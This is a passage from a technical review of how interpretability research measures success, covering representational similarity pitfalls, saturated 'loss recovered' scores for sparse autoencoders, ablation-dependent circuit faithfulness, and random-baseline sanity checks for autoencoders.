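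They first trained an image network normally on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart its ten classes lay in its last convolutional layer. Then they added one pixel to every image, at a position that depended only on the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the distances between the classes in the normal network. For example, if the normal network placed cats near dogs, the cat pixel was near the dog pixel.

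Networks trained on the altered images classified them perfectly, but did little better than chance without the pixel. The normal network was equally accurate with and without it. On images with the pixel, RSA between these networks and normal ones was almost as high as between two normal networks. Other networks also relied on a single pixel, but its positions were unrelated to the normal network's class distances. Their RSA with normal networks was much lower, so the high score came from how the pixels were arranged.

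Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The data covered 3,200 images in eight categories, and this time a patch of 5 by 5 pixels indicated each image's category. Networks that relied on the patch matched the macaque data as well as a normally trained network did. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.38).

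In their last experiment, they placed the pixels by hand without using any brain data, which partly answers the objection that nobody would find such well-placed patches in a real dataset. They put the pixels for people and animals close together and those for inanimate things farther away. Within the first group, they put faces near faces and bodies near bodies. On 92 test images, networks that relied on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as normal networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference). With randomly placed pixels, the score was significantly lower. Any feature, such as colour or texture, that follows the same hierarchy of categories could have a similar effect.

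The two brain comparisons are weakened by a mismatch in inputs, because the macaques and people had looked at the original images while the networks processed altered ones. On the original images, the pixel-based networks scored low. The comparison between two networks does not have this mismatch. But Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that none of the experiments shows that a shortcut of this kind produced the published matches between networks and brains.

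Other work makes it plausible that ordinary images contain such confounds. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) re-examined the same macaque data and found that much of networks' success at predicting the recordings came from the image backgrounds, though they studied a fitted prediction rather than RSA. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) identifies a more general confound, the similarity of the inputs, which could explain why Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks.

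Researchers can correct for a confound they have measured, but Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is enough for natural images, where the relevant features are unknown and may occur throughout the dataset.

Braun and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error, in which RSA results change although the network's function does not. The inputs can also contribute to this error. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs allow functionally equivalent representations to have different similarity matrices, and that continued training can make a network drift among these representations.

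Some researchers would reply that a representation is just an arrangement of inputs relative to one another, so a high RSA score is correct by definition. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected with an example that the supplement retells. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both cases, but the position means different things. Even someone who accepts the definition has to say which inputs it covers, since two systems can arrange one set of inputs the same way and another set differently.

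### Inputs that separate the explanations

Such systems are better told apart with inputs that have some of the candidate features but not others. Photographs of animals and ordinary objects cannot show whether a system responds to being an animal or to looking like one. A 2019 experiment by Bracci and colleagues added objects that look like animals. According to *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, the two image networks they tested grouped these lookalikes with other objects and showed no sign of grouping them with animals. The human visual system tends to do the reverse. *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* (Chen, Leys and colleagues, 2023) found that the brain's first responses to lookalikes closely resemble its responses to animals.

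Unfamiliar shapes can also reveal differences between networks and brains. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 image networks with brain scans. Several networks matched early visual areas as well as people's scans matched one another when the images showed everyday objects, but none did when they showed artificial shapes. The comparison between the two kinds of object used only six people, but the images had no deliberately added shortcut.

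### How far the vowel results generalise

The results on which vowels to include and how finely to group them come only from English, the one language in the study with enough categories. They apply most directly to research that averages inputs into a few rows. Machine learning researchers often use a thousand or more individual inputs, and the narrowing spread in the vowel data suggests that random differences between such large samples matter less. But all the inputs in a large sample can still share a bias, and the sample may include few or none of the rare inputs that matter most for safety.

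The reference also has limits. Khaous and Wisniewski computed it separately from two halves of the recordings, and the median agreement between the two versions was 0.997 across languages. The reference is therefore stable, but it could still be wrong, because a consistent error in estimating formants would appear in both halves. A model that matches two formants more closely is also not necessarily better, since speech carries other information and a useful model may arrange vowels partly by that.

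Of the study's other findings, only the one about the choice of layer was tested outside speech. The researchers compared three vision models with simple baselines on dSprites, a set of artificial images generated from known factors, so the reference is exact. ResNet-50 averaged 0.731 at its best layers, compared with 0.693 for raw pixels. When the researchers fixed the same relative depth for every model, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605, below raw pixels. Nobody has yet used images or text to repeat the test of which categories to include, so the figure of 0.146 has been shown only for small sets of English vowels, but the argument about rows and columns applies to any similarity score.

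## Ratio scores near 100% that hide large losses

Khaous and Wisniewski could interpret a score of 0.900 only by placing it between the scores of untrained networks and an exact match. Ratio scores for explanations have such a scale built in, where a deliberately bad substitute scores 0% and the original network scores 100%. But researchers choose the substitute, and if it performs badly enough, almost any explanation scores close to 100%.

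### Zeros as the floor

Loss recovered, the usual ratio score for sparse autoencoders, takes its floor from a run in which zeros replace one layer's activations. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in is 3, and the loss with zeros is 13. The score is

loss recovered = (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

Now suppose the loss with zeros is 26. The score rises to 23/24, or about 96%, although the autoencoder is the same and the model that contains it makes the same predictions.

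A floor of 26 is realistic. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) lists the losses of Gemma-7B, an open Google model, with and without zeroing. The original loss is 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, removes everything the model has computed so far and raises the loss to 16.2 at layer 6, 30.4 at layer 13, 19.6 at layer 20 and 12.5 at layer 27. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would also produce a loss of about 12.5, so the floor is worse than uniform guessing at three of these four layers.

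Zeroing a single component does much less damage, because the residual stream carries the rest of the information past it. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP processes each position separately. The next table shows the score that a hypothetical explanation would get if it added 0.1 to the loss, based on the measured losses for layer 13.

| What the explanation replaces | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
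|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 30.36 | 99.6% |
| MLP output | 2.59 | −121% |
| Attention output | 2.56 | −614% |

The model's predictions are equally bad in all three cases. The negative scores are useful because they show that deleting the component would have done less harm than replacing it with its explanation. The residual stream's score is based on the same comparison, but deleting the residual stream destroys the whole model, so it is easy to do less harm than that.

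Scores can also exceed 100%, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues found with autoencoders for the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma. On the text they used, which differed somewhat from Gemma's training data, the model predicted better when they replaced these activations with an average.

### How much training a rise in loss undoes

A language model's loss falls slowly as developers spend more computing power on training, so a small increase can undo a great deal of training. Suppose the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. The exponent is only illustrative, and the formula leaves out irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training could remove. Reducing the loss from 3 to 2 then takes

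(3/2)^(1/0.05) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

times as much compute. The spliced model that recovers 91% of the loss therefore predicts no better than a model trained with about 1/3,300 of the compute. By the same formula, that much weaker model would also "recover" 91%, although it explains nothing about the original.

The factor depends on the assumed curve and the starting loss. It is about 1,500 on a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.5 and an exponent of −0.15 for the rest of the loss. On the first curve, a rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 corresponds to 8 times less compute, and a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 corresponds to 315 times less. Loss recovered is linear in the loss, so it falls by the same amount for both rises if the gap between floor and ceiling is the same.

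In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the network. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but substituting its reconstruction into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They reported the 98.2% figure only for completeness, because loss recovered is measured against zeroing the residual stream, which is so damaging that even a very poor explanation can score well.

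The two figures are compatible. On the illustrative curve, cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by 12%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.24, which is 1.8% of the distance from 2 to a floor of about 15.6. Gemma's floors are in a similar range.

A score this close to its limit is saturated, so important differences hardly change it. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, one percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to 0.28 in loss. On the illustrative curve, a score of 99.9% corresponds to about 80% of the training compute and a score of 99% to about 12%. Explained variance can also saturate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if all activations lie along one direction, infinitely many autoencoders reconstruct them perfectly, and two such autoencoders can use almost unrelated features.

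Loss recovered can also saturate before an autoencoder's features stop changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Loss recovered was already close to its final value at 5 million tokens. But in one of their Gemma-2-2B autoencoders, only 2% of the features at that point closely matched features from the full run, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

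Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report a series of compute equivalents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers, into about 10,000 simple pieces, of which about 205 matter for any given token. They then ran the model with different selections of pieces and, for each selection, found the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss. The last column of the table shows what loss recovered would be if the loss with zeros were 11, which is roughly the loss from guessing uniformly at random among 60,000 tokens.

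| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered | Loss recovered (floor of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces active | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.3% |

The compute figures fall more than tenfold between the second row and the last, while loss recovered falls by less than four points.

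### When rankings survive a bad floor

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare a new type of autoencoder, the Gated autoencoder, with the standard type, using loss recovered with zeroing as the baseline. They consider zeroing too poor a baseline but defend their results. The score is one minus the ratio of the loss that the reconstruction adds to the loss that zeroing adds. For a fixed model, layer and text, the denominator is the same for every autoencoder, so whichever one adds less loss gets the higher score, whether the baseline uses zeros or an average. Plotting the added loss itself would have produced curves of the same shape with different axis labels.

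This defence is sound for the comparison Rajamanoharan and colleagues made, in which Gated autoencoders reconstructed activations better at the same number of active features. It doesn't extend to comparisons between layers or models, where the denominator differs, and it doesn't show that the best autoencoder in a ranking is good. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with comparing layers or models and suggest that the raw increase in loss may be more informative. They also published the ablated losses, so readers can convert the scores back to added loss. For example, a score of 99% for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B means an added loss of 0.17. In their next paper, they reported added loss directly.

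Compute equivalents take more work to calculate. Besides the autoencoder and the model, researchers need the losses of smaller models from the same family, or of the same model earlier in its training. Fitting a precise curve to those losses is difficult, but smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and many developers release a range of sizes. The added loss is enough for comparing two autoencoders at the same layer, while a claim about how much of a model an explanation captures justifies the extra work.

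### Other floors and scores without floors

Mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their average over many texts, gives a more reasonable zero point. An autoencoder with no active features can still output a constant. If that constant is the average activation, the autoencoder scores 0 with mean ablation but above 0 with zero ablation. With a mean-ablated loss of 8, the autoencoder in the first example would score 83% instead of 91%.

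Mean ablation raises the floor of the scale from worse than guessing, but the scale is still generous. If every position in the residual stream contains the same average vector, the later layers get no information about the text and can at best predict each token according to its overall frequency.

Scores computed with the two floors also can't be compared directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that major evaluations of autoencoders use different floors. Makelov and others argue for mean ablation, while Karvonen and colleagues use zero ablation in their benchmark.

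KL divergence needs no floor, because it directly compares the probabilities from the original and altered models. It also detects changes that leave the average loss the same. Suppose the original model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 in each of two texts, and each text has only one alternative word. After the replacement, the probabilities of the correct words are 0.8 and 0.3125. The average loss is unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.3125 equals 0.5 × 0.5, so loss recovered is 100% with any floor. The average KL divergence is 0.15, because both predictions have changed.

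Whether a score should count such changes depends on its purpose. An explanation of why a model is confidently wrong must reproduce the model's mistakes, but reproducing them doesn't improve the loss. Some differences between predictions, though, may be noise that doesn't need explaining. A raw KL value is also hard to interpret, because the same divergence can mean more damage in a stronger model. A strong model could lose much of its internal computation and still predict the most common words correctly.

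Compute equivalents give the clearest sense of scale, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparing them across models assumes similar training efficiency. The lookup method can also overstate the equivalent compute, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long training run usually has a higher loss than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. A model trained that way could match the spliced model's loss with even less compute. Even at equal loss, a model with a damaged layer may fail at different things than a model with less training.

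Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow no common standard. *SAEBench*, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, still uses zeros as the baseline for loss recovered, as does *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on autoencoders made of several specialised parts. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good trade-off between fidelity and the number of active features necessary but not sufficient, and warn that small gains in this trade-off do not necessarily make an autoencoder more useful.

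Other papers avoid ratios. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studies a model of patients' medical histories and reports KL divergence and the share of the model's top predictions that stay the same, which is 98.6% and 98.1% for its two layers. This share is simple to understand, but it depends on how many of the predictions are easy, and the test positions included boundaries between parts of a record and dates of birth as well as clinical events.

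*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports the raw loss after replacing all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with sparse approximations. The loss was 3.90, and further training of the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44. A model that was sparse from the start and trained on about 140 times as much text reached 3.45. Comparing with a working alternative like this one is more informative than measuring the distance from a destroyed model. Bushnaq and colleagues combine the raw loss with compute equivalents, which they note few others report. The only comparable figure they found was the 10% for GPT-4.

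### Circuits and what replaces the rest of the network

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe performs a particular task. It might be a few attention heads (the units that move information between positions) and the connections between them. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model can still do the task. They usually call the result faithfulness.

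For an autoencoder, the choice of ablation affects only the floor and leaves the loss with the reconstruction unchanged. For a circuit, it also affects the measured value, because the ablation determines what replaces the rest of the network when the circuit runs. Changing the ablation can therefore reverse the ranking of two circuits, so the argument that a bad floor leaves rankings unchanged does not hold for circuits.

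Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices of procedure matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two used the same procedure. Their main case was a circuit that Wang and others (2023) found in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". The score is the circuit's gap between the logits (raw outputs) for the right and wrong names, divided by the full model's gap.

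Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% by replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences containing three different names. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure while keeping the circuit the same.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
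| Ablate at every word position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the right name comes second | Higher than when it comes first |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

The median score was well above 100% when the test ablated connections and kept to the word positions that Wang and others had specified. This is the most worrying result, because that version of the test best matches the definition of the circuit. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Something outside the circuit must normally weaken this preference, so the circuit leaves out part of how the model does the task.

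The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that high because they are divided by the full model's own preference, which is sometimes close to zero. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. The 98% figure looks better but hides that the circuit's gap is too small on one sentence and far too large on the other. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

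They think the ablation helps define the task, and they don't conclude that one ablation is correct and the others are wrong. Zeros also remove the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit tested with zeros has to include the part of the model that predicts this. An average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny networks compiled from known programs, so the true circuit was known. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) breaks the program. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation but searched for it using activations from other inputs,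 and all three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Circuit benchmarks since 2025

A benchmark can at least fix these choices in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, pair every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, such as the same question with the answer options in a different order. They replace everything outside the circuit with the activations from the counterfactual prompt. The score for one circuit has the usual form:

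faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Methods for finding circuits can produce them at any size, so Mueller and colleagues compute this ratio at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. They plot the ratio against size and report two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so ratios above 100% improve a circuit's score. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 100%, so ratios above 100% worsen the score, and 0 is best. Reporting both resolves an ambiguity in earlier work, where some researchers wanted to find the parts that help with a task and others wanted every part that affects it.

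For GPT-2 on the task of choosing the right name, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and the best method reached 0.02. For Llama-3.1 8B on difficult school science questions, random circuits had a CMD of 0.74 and the best method reached 0.18.

If circuits recover nothing at any size up to half of the connections, and only the whole network scores 100%, the area is 0.5 + 0.25, which gives the score of 0.75. But a method whose circuits fail completely with 0.5% of the connections or fewer, and work perfectly from 1% upwards, has a CMD below 0.01. The performance of very small circuits, which are the easiest for a person to study, therefore has almost no effect on CMD, though it is visible in the full curve.

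Methods also score better on the benchmark when they search with the same ablation it uses for testing. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which quickly estimates the effect of each connection, had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 when it used counterfactual prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the first setting resembles the test more closely. But when they ran both versions on a small model trained to contain a known circuit, the version with averages was slightly better at ranking the true connections above the others, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The gap is small and comes from one artificial model, but it suggests that a large lead on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a more accurate circuit.

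Researchers still use both areas, including in a public competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. Other components may take over if the circuit is missing. The paper therefore also replaces the circuit's own activations and measures how far performance drops.

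The ratio is also unreliable for single prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuits behind a model's answer to a single question. It finds this normalised score unstable on general datasets such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and proposes a different measure.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the choice of ablation changes which circuit scores best. They made same-size variants of known circuits by swapping some components for others. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also did the task better on new prompts. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. For the test on new prompts, they always filled in the rest of the network with activations from other prompts.

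One task was to complete a range of years with a later year. When the faithfulness score also used activations from other prompts, it ranked the worse variant higher in 4.4% of pairs. With zeros, it did so in 53.4% of pairs, about as often as chance. The variants it wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 percentage points less accurate on average. On the task of choosing the right name, however, zeros did better than averages, misranking 19.5% of pairs compared with 24.7%.

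The problem also affects circuits found by common search methods. Across four such methods, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when both tests used activations from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the unnatural inputs that a circuit's components get when the rest of the network is ablated. When they restored certain signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

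The test on new prompts is also an ablation test, so it can't establish that ablating with activations from other prompts ranks circuits correctly and ablating with zeros doesn't. The results show that the two methods can give opposite rankings. The lower misranking rates within one type of ablation are harder to dismiss, although some come from comparing probabilities in one test with final answers in the other.

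Some researchers now report results for more than one ablation. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) does this by default because a single score can reverse the ranking of methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments and repeats them with averages. Others choose one ablation and explain why. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages both for the rest of the network and for the floor.

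*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses averages, because using activations from other prompts made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the name task, where averages gave higher scores, so neither method is always stricter. The circuits in the 2025 paper still fell short of causal scrubbing, a more demanding test that replaces activations wherever the explanation implies the change should make no difference.

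*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a chance baseline by comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100, so size alone doesn't explain its score. But random circuits are easy to beat. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, they recover almost nothing until they include most of the network.

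## Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze some of a sparse autoencoder's weights at random values, trained the rest, and found that several standard scores hardly dropped. They also trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Most of these reconstructed the data fairly well but found few of the features. Both results challenge the common inference that an autoencoder which reconstructs activations well from a few active features must have found the directions the network uses.

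### A test with known features

For the artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and called these the true features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 true features with varying strengths. The autoencoders also had 3,200 features with 20 active on average, so their size and sparsity matched the data. The researchers counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the learned dictionary was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

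The four designs they tested limit the number of active features in different ways. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input by itself.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic test, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

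### Why the error says little about the features

In the realistic version, an autoencoder can reconstruct well without the right features largely because reconstruction error hardly depends on rare features. The features occur independently and their directions all have length 1, so each contributes to the total variance roughly in proportion to its frequency. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of the variance, and the rarest half produce about 0.7%. An autoencoder could miss the rarest 1,600 features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

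When all features are equally common, frequency can't explain the failures. They occur because many other dictionaries reconstruct the data almost as well. Given an arbitrary vector in 100 dimensions and 3,200 unrelated random directions, the closest direction typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with the vector, so it accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the process on the remainder, each step removes roughly a tenth of what is left. After 20 steps, about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, remains. An unrelated dictionary could therefore explain close to 90% of the variance with 20 active features, if those features were chosen well.

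Matching Pursuit reconstructs better than an ordinary encoder because it chooses features one at a time instead of all in a single step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it does this by exploiting chance overlaps between features, without learning the true ones.

Lower error still favours the true dictionary in principle, because it could reconstruct the data perfectly if the encoder always chose the right features. For some data, however, another dictionary can do so too. Suppose two features point along the axes (1,0) and (0,1), always occur together, and have strengths between 4 and 5. Every such activation is also a sum of positive amounts of (5,4) and (4,5). Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly with two active features, but the second dictionary's directions have a cosine of at most about 0.78 with the true features. Sparsity would favour the true dictionary only if the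 features sometimes occurred separately. Mathematicians call a dictionary non-identifiable when the data don't uniquely determine it.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, where partly frozen TopK autoencoders came about as close to trained ones as partly frozen autoencoders of other designs did.

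### More realistic artificial data

The features in this test are independent, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic features would only make the problem harder. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, lets researchers test this claim. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 features, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

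Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking.

| Design, 20 active features | Explained variance | Average cosine between each true feature and its closest match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
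| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

In these results the two columns rank the designs identically, so selecting by explained variance would have identified the best one, but it still made all of them look better than they were. The disagreement about Matryoshka suggests that training settings matter as much as the design, and that recovery rates on one artificial dataset poorly predict those on another.

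### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three that they had deliberately weakened. Most of their tests used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, with about 160 active per token.

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
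- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, but only while its cosine with its starting point is at least 0.8.
- The frozen encoder computes each feature's activity from a fixed random direction. Training adjusts only the activity thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, one copy of a language model described a feature from texts that activated it, and another copy used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. For causal editing, they tried to make the model say that Paris is in Japan, without changing other facts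 about Paris, by copying over some of the features for "Tokyo".

| Score | Best baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each score, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for explained variance and causal editing. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything. Across all models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two variants are equal.

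### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't represent meaningful features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. That bound is correct, but a direction can be useful without being that close to a feature.

Let u be a random starting direction and f a feature the autoencoder would benefit from learning. In a space with this many dimensions, u and f are almost perpendicular, so the direction 0.8u + 0.6f has length 1, a cosine of 0.8 with u, which the rule allows, and a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Every direction in the soft-frozen decoder can therefore move much closer to a useful feature, although a cosine of 0.6 is too low for the feature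 to count as recovered in the artificial test.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, so we can see how much this freedom matters. All the results below are for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Decoder directions | Highest possible cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Within cosine 0.80 of the start | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
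| Within cosine 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Within cosine 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen | about 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and causal editing scores both fall sharply when the decoder's directions are completely frozen, so much of the soft-frozen decoder's performance on these measures comes from learning. The probing score is slightly higher with the completely frozen decoder than with the soft-frozen one. The headline value of 0.69 comes from a different frozen decoder, whose random directions vary in the same way as real activations, so they already contain some information about the data.

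The probing and interpretability results have a simpler explanation. Both scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is the fairer control for interpretability, and it does much worse. Only about 30% of its features score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averages 0.90. The interpretability score can therefore detect random activity patterns, but it doesn't test whether the decoder's directions are right.

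The near-ties on causal editing at other layers are also less informative than they look. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often the other facts stay unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so the baselines were matching autoencoders that had almost no success at the task.

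The experiment still shows that high scores don't guarantee that the learned directions are correct. The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, went further and suggested that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms. The later version describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders.

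### Tasks on which training helps

The survey by Shi and colleagues is the closest thing to a published reply. They accept that frozen dictionaries approach trained ones on several common scores, but point out that frozen dictionaries do worse at controlling a specific behaviour with a few edits. The test comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025). It uses a task in which GPT-2 has to choose the right name, and measures whether changing a small number of features has the same effect as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt.

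Shi and colleagues also describe a test on models trained to predict chess moves, where the position of every piece is known. The best autoencoders' features could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85. Autoencoders trained on a chess model with random weights scored 0.01, so the test detects learned information. Linear probes on the trained model reached 0.98, which shows that the autoencoders missed some of this information. The test also needed a control for pieces that had never left their starting squares. Because there were many of them, the score was 0.52 even at an early layer that contained little information about the board. Leaving those squares out lowered it to 0.01.

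*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity on matching corresponding items, such as formal mathematical statements or terms in different languages. The trained encoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the model's unprocessed activations. The researchers had decided in advance which result would change their conclusion.

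Beating a random control is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used autoencoder features to control one mechanism in a model of astronomical images. All 15 autoencoders beat a random direction, but 13 did worse than a baseline that needed only a single subtraction. Changing only the training seed altered an autoencoder's result by up to 18.4 percentage points, even though the autoencoder explained about 97% of the variance.

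### An audit of SAEBench

If frozen autoencoders can score nearly as well as trained ones, the scores may also be too crude to distinguish trained autoencoders from each other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this for SAEBench, the standard collection of scores by Karvonen and colleagues.

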